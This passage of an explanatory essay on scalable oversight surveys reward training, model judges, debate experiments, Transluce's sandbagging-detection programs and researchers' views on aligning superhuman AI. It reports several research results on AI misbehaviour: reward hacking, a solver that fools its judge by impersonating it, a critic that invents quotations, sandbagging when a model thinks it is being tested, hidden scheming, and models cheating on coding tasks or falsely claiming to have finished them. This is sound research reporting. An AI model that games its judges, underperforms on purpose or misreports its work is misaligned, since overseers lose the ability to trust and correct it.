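Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four have the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

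R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write longer answers and recheck its steps without being shown how to reason through the problems. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made it slightly less accurate. This is a small example of the legibility tax that OpenAI had measured in 2024.

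The DeepSeek team chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, even ones that grade each step. It had found that the models being trained exploit these reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models is expensive. *VeriGate* (2026) makes the same objection to using learned step graders as the main reward.

Some researchers have since returned to grading steps, while relying less on human labellers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step with an ordinary program, which is possible when the steps have a precisely specified form. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a grader for natural-language proofs that is trained on labels based on the proof checker Lean.

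### Was oversight still urgent?

Verifiable rewards made the oversight problem look less urgent. Automated tests avoid reviewer fatigue, and they can pass a program that no person could follow. DeepSeek's researchers see great potential for this kind of training on any task that a verifier can evaluate, however complex it is for people.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to this ideal. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution could speed up theoretical alignment work by using proofs as a clean reward. People would still have to decide whether a theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems, because Lean cannot check that.

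Companies removed human judges mainly from work that was already easy to grade, and automatic checks also miss some bad solutions. A program can pass its tests by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, and the careless solution to the fraction problem would earn full reward.

*The Weakest Link* (2026) reports that models trained on final answers with DeepSeek's algorithm often got the answers right, but their reasoning could be flawed. When a model judge compared solutions and looked for gaps in the logic, it preferred theirs only 25.5% of the time on one set of problems and 30.9% on another. In one case, the model had learned a rounding trick that produced the right number.

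OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its tests of o1, and Anthropic's automated researchers later found ways to cheat on their scores. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who observed that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no strong argument that a model which cheats in small ways would behave well once it could do something much worse.

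Verifiable rewards also don't cover most kinds of work. DeepSeek's researchers noted that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. The same is true of much alignment research. If companies can train models to write faster code but not to recognize a bad safety argument, AI may speed up the development of powerful systems more than it speeds up work on making them safe.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks, too, are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so a model can score well on them and still do poorly at a real job. The research group Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards it sets for people. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of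 six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

### Model judges and written rubrics

When no program can check the work, developers often ask another model to judge it, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI. DeepSeek did this for general questions. Its earlier model, V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomized. The researchers trained a reward model on 66,000 of these pairs. They used it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

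A written rubric gives the judge more guidance by listing what to look for and how many points each item is worth. For the house-survey summaries, a rubric might give five points for reporting every serious defect, three for saying when the surveyor could not find a cause, and two for being easy to read. The tedious summary that mentioned the damp would score 8, and the smooth one that left it out would score 2.

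This works because whoever wrote the rubric knew that omissions were a danger. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that fixing the faults of model judges often means bringing human experts back to design rubrics and select data. A rubric saves experts from grading every answer, but it cannot check for a fault that none of them thought of.

A model can also criticize its own work. Irving believes companies have used self-critique in training since o1, alongside verifiable rewards, though he told 80,000 Hours that he was not certain because he had not worked at one during that time. He thinks self-critique can extend training to fuzzier tasks but eventually breaks down.

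Irving used Go to show how training against a weak standard goes wrong. A program that trains only to beat one weak opponent learns bad moves that happen to work on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A model that trains against a fixed judge can learn bad habits in the same way.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that model judges with no special training are easy to exploit even in school mathematics. The wrong answers they accepted were ordinary incorrect solutions, so a developer could not catch the problem by searching for strange text or known tricks.

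In a 2023 study cited by Elasky and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that strong model judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards long answers and towards their own. If a developer used such a model's verdicts as its own reward, training would reinforce whatever features of its answers the model already rated highly.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that the good behaviour developers train into a single model does not automatically carry over to a team of copies of that model, apparently in part because responsibility is spread among them. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety specification restored the good behaviour. The researchers studied only Claude models, and they looked at how agents work together, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that judge one another's work.

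### Training with a critic

Most earlier studies of AI critics, including OpenAI's work on CriticGPT and Google DeepMind's 2024 debate experiments, tested whether criticism helped a judge but did not train a model on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added this training step in August 2026.

Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play two roles. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob criticizes her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

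When Alice trained without Bob, she soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without him, and 77.3% for a model trained with an automatic check. Debate therefore closed

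$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

of the gap. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

In early trials, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers solved this with limits of up to 150 words, although a short limit can also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. They told him to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong, and late in training he rarely conceded.

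When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably teach models to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. Debate's inventors hoped in 2018 that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. This experiment suggests that whether it is easier depends heavily on the rules and the judge.

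The researchers also told Alice to deceive by giving wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote that she was supposed to. After training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems. This is encouraging, but a written instruction is probably much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

A critic also has to know something the judge does not. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, without training them. In three pairs, debate lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a wrong answer. Judges in those pairs also tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it.

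*ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to reconsider its own answers to science questions. The model earns reward for correcting a mistake and loses reward for abandoning a right answer under pressure. Training improved its accuracy after reconsidering, but the questions had known answers, and the researchers expected open-ended ones to need stronger judges. Kenton and colleagues likewise said the most critical open question was whether the benefits of debate would carry over to tasks without an answer key.

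### Transluce's oversight model

The research organization Transluce wants to turn oversight into a task with checkable answers. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 paper that named scalable oversight, set out the plan in July 2026. His *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposed training one model to answer questions about another, such as whether the second model has a goal it would not disclose.

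In one example, the question is when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse when it thinks someone is testing it. The oversight model would turn this into a short Python program:

1. Generate 20 tasks of some kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. Give each task to the model twice, once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]" and once without.
3. Have a judge model rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
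4. Report whether the average without the label is more than 1.5 points higher.

If the averages are 7.8 without the label and 5.9 with it, the gap is 1.9 and the program reports sandbagging. To find when a model sandbags, the oversight model would predict which kinds of task lead to that result. Anyone could then run the program to check the prediction.

Transluce plans to generate many such programs, partly from published research papers, and train the oversight model to predict some of their outputs from others. It would then use verifiable rewards to teach the model harder oversight tasks, and finally teach it to answer questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be "wrong", because the outputs come from running the programs.

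That is true of the outputs, but a program may not capture the question a person had in mind. A model that recognizes a test from the task itself may do equally badly with and without the label, in which case the program would find no gap and miss the sandbagging. The judge model inside the program can also make mistakes. Steinhardt hypothesizes that such programs can express any well-defined oversight question, and he wants people to run and examine the code behind each answer. They would have much less to check than if they evaluated the model's behaviour directly, but they would still have to notice what the program fails to test.

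## How researchers judge the agenda's results

Between November 2025 and November 2026, Hubinger, Irving and Christiano each said publicly how likely they thought people were to keep control of AI more capable than themselves. None thought existing methods were known to be enough, but they gave different reasons.

### Supervisors in the wrong order

80,000 Hours asked Irving in 2026 how he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to align superintelligence. He expected them to combine character training, which tries to give a model good values and habits, with some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. As models become more capable than their human overseers, they do more of the supervising, so they must already behave well enough to do it properly.

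Irving explained that the difficulty is that each supervisor has to come before the model it trains. If developers already had a perfect superintelligence, it could supervise the training of every weaker model, and the companies' present algorithms might be good enough. Irving hopes that a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour will bring its successors closer still, but he also thinks that some training methods may end badly from any starting point.

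He said that nobody can yet prove that an oversight method would work reliably, even in a toy mathematical setting. His own theorems about debate don't provide such a proof, because they assume that the honest side can set out a suitable argument. That assumption may not hold in the toy system he described, which relies on many superhuman rules of thumb. Barnes had pointed out in 2021 that a model may be unable to defend such rules step by step.

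Experiments have not settled the matter either. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but models stop reasoning coherently after a few turns. Irving concluded that researchers are not yet testing the situation they care about. A short exchange gives a liar little room to build an obfuscated argument, so finding few such arguments in experiments with models would not be very reassuring.

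### Irving against Yudkowsky

In August 2026 Irving debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by stating beliefs the other might reject, and each raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

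Yudkowsky's claim is partly about institutions, so a method that worked in theory would not refute it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, sets out the wider case. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They argue that AI will not stop improving at human level, and that a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. They also point out that AI can overtake people quickly. Go programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI overtook researchers that fast, a plan in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one would have little time to work.

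A commenter on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* objected to debate in particular, arguing that debaters capable enough to be useful would subvert the judging instead of winning by argument. The commenter thought Yudkowsky held a similar view. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment, the model solving mathematics problems did a mild version of this by learning to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Adding a critic kept the solver's accuracy from collapsing, which counts in debate's favour. But both models were small and could only write text, and the researchers also had to restrict the critic.

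Irving and Yudkowsky agree more about policy than about how hard the problem is. *The Problem* calls for an aggressive policy response, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was "Now". He thinks the training methods that work may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't. A company might accept that slowdown during a temporary pause, but would be unlikely to in a race. In 2018, Christiano called a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed" because he wanted methods that developers would adopt without outside pressure. Irving's more relaxed standard depends on governments to apply some of that pressure.

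### What Hubinger thought researchers had not yet faced

Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for his colleagues and published a version in November 2025. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried, because he thought researchers had so far faced only the easy version of the problem.

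When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether anything is wrong, they can correct the fault and check again. They cannot do this once the work is too complex to follow or the faults are too subtle to notice. Hubinger thought that models had not reached that point. Reviewers needed AI help with some records because the models did so much that the records were very long, but people could still have understood the work.

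A year later, some people had largely stopped reading the models' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another said the staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. Hubinger may still have been right that people could follow the work if they took the time, but being able to follow it is no protection if they don't read it.

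The paper proposes that an independent auditor pick pieces of research and have the people responsible explain them without AI assistance. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. Such audits would show whether people had paid attention, but would not help with research that no person could understand.

Hubinger made a similar argument about hidden aims. Researchers had caught models pretending to be aligned, but those models wrote their bad intentions openly in their reasoning. He expected later models to hide them better. Developers could not then reliably check the result of training, so they would have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning they would need good reasons to trust a training method before using it. He thought the best evidence would come from testing the method on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned in ways they could detect.

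He wanted scalable oversight that could keep improving without correct answers from people, and thought models were becoming capable enough to get some of the ideas "off the ground". That assessment is hopeful, but it describes a modest result for a research programme that had been running for more than a decade.

### More hopeful views

One reader of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* thought Hubinger overstated the size of the final step. The reader argued that developers already have fairly smart, very well aligned models, which can oversee slightly smarter successors. A new model is also weaker than its overseer for most of its training, the reader added, so developers can instil good values early and try to preserve them. This is close to the bootstrapping Christiano proposed in 2014. It works if small steps are easier to check and the overseer's mistakes do not build up.

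Others have become more confident for broader reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The researcher Quintin Pope told Liron Shapira that he thought alignment had been "basically solved".

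Garriga-Alonso argues mostly from how AI has developed, saying that language models gain an understanding of human values from human writing and have improved gradually enough for developers to learn from their failures. Both developments make the overseer's job easier, but neither shows that debate or similar methods work. Dalrymple was optimistic about having AI oversee AI, particularly because current models were better aligned than he had expected.

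Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, gave the most favourable assessment of the methods themselves. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He also expected "lots of stuff" to start breaking down once models were far more capable than people. Leike agreed that the hardest test was still to come. He said researchers were doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

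Christiano's view falls between these and Yudkowsky's. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A combination could have better odds. If three approaches each had a 30% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be about 66%. But the best-known oversight proposals share assumptions, as Dai complained in 2018, so they may well fail together.

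Patel adds that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. In the interview, Christiano said people would quite likely lose control at some point during such a period. The plan therefore leaves the hardest research until the time when he thinks mistakes would be most dangerous.

### Do the companies use it?

"Comprehension Audits" (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that no frontier AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a protocol. If it is, the companies' plans depend on methods they have not yet been seen to use in production.

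| What counts as a protocol | What companies have documented |
|---|---|
| A model's judgments replace some human ratings | DeepSeek used its V3 model's comparisons of answers to train a reward model for DeepSeek-R1 |
| AI critics help people rate answers | OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process |
| AI systems debate, or form a chain in which each helps people judge the next | Experiments, including Google DeepMind's 2026 debate training, but no use in a released model |

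If the first row counts, the claim is false. There is a good case for counting it, because training with AI feedback addresses the shortage of human attention that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. Irving also lists Constitutional AI among the oversight methods that obfuscated arguments could defeat. The self-critique he believes companies use in training would count too.

Bodkin and colleagues meant something narrower. They quoted Bowman and colleagues' definition, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people, and cited Google DeepMind's 2024 study of debate as their example of progress. In that sense, the claim appears to be correct. DeepSeek's judge had no second AI to challenge it, and there was no particular reason to expect it to judge a much stronger student model well. OpenAI's announcement is a borderline case, because critics do help people notice mistakes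 they would otherwise miss, but the company did not report how much of its training used critics.

Companies also keep many of their training methods secret, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none of them use debate. Hubinger, who works at one of them, wrote in 2025 that production alignment training still relied heavily on people reviewing the results and trying again.

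The agenda has clearly influenced how people work. The 2017 method of learning from comparisons became a standard way to train chatbots, and AI feedback grew out of it. In a 2016 essay, Christiano urged researchers to prepare for advanced AI built without fundamentally new ideas. Morgan S (2026) writes in *Prosaic AI alignment* that most of the field now approaches the problem this way, though people may no longer remember Christiano's reasons.

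None of this shows that the methods work on tasks beyond human ability. A company may adopt AI feedback because it is cheaper than human feedback, and on ordinary tasks it can check that the resulting model is good. In an undated talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described the proposals for scalable oversight as ideas and said, "We don't really know how well they work".

### The four-year goal

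OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, then use it to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027. The team no longer exists, but one can still judge progress against its goal.

The first part is well under way. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, according to "Comprehension Audits". "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person can do this without understanding the result. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths and how often people have to step in. Neither company has proposed a level at which such figures would trigger limits.

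These figures cover AI research in general, not alignment. Alignment is much further behind, since Hubinger, Irving and Christiano all still regard the problem as unsolved.

Hubinger calls automating alignment research a very good plan, but not a reason for people to stop doing the research themselves. He says they need to work on the hard problems to know what to ask AI agents to do and whether the answers are any good. If they wait, there may also be too little time left. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), accepts that the plan could fail in many ways but says researchers "should be trying extremely hard to make it work". He argues that if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research depends on a few slow humans, safety will fall behind.

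### Safety assessments that look right

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a failure that could occur even if no AI system sabotaged the research, and explains why debate may not be enough. Irving, one of debate's inventors, wrote it with Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and Jacob Pfau at the UK AI Security Institute.

In one scenario, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the chance that the next is scheming, or secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Nobody can measure this chance directly, because releasing a powerful system to see what it does would be too dangerous. Researchers must instead use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal. People judge such questions badly, and agents trained on their judgments will too.

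An agent might also make a mistake that few people would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. Current failures are often easier to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

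In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to give it up, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe and release it, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

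An assessment can also go wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose the chance that a new agent is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$ to 1, or about a 0.1% chance that it is scheming. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

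$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 10\%$$

which is about a hundred times higher. Agents could produce far more papers than this, with shared weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling can yet deal with this. Some questions remain hard to judge even after the assessment is split up, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to a real one. Splitting still helps if each question is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method recombines them satisfactorily. An agent could pick the few most important papers for people to read, but they would have to trust its choice.

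One proposed remedy is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Researchers would score the condensed version by whether a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from it. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to consider, but a mistake shared by all the original research could remain in the condensed version.

Researchers propose testing new oversight methods on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching, and on research completed after a model's training cutoff. Both have known answers, so researchers could check whether a method had misled its overseers. They would still have to decide how far to trust the method on a system whose work no expert could grade.
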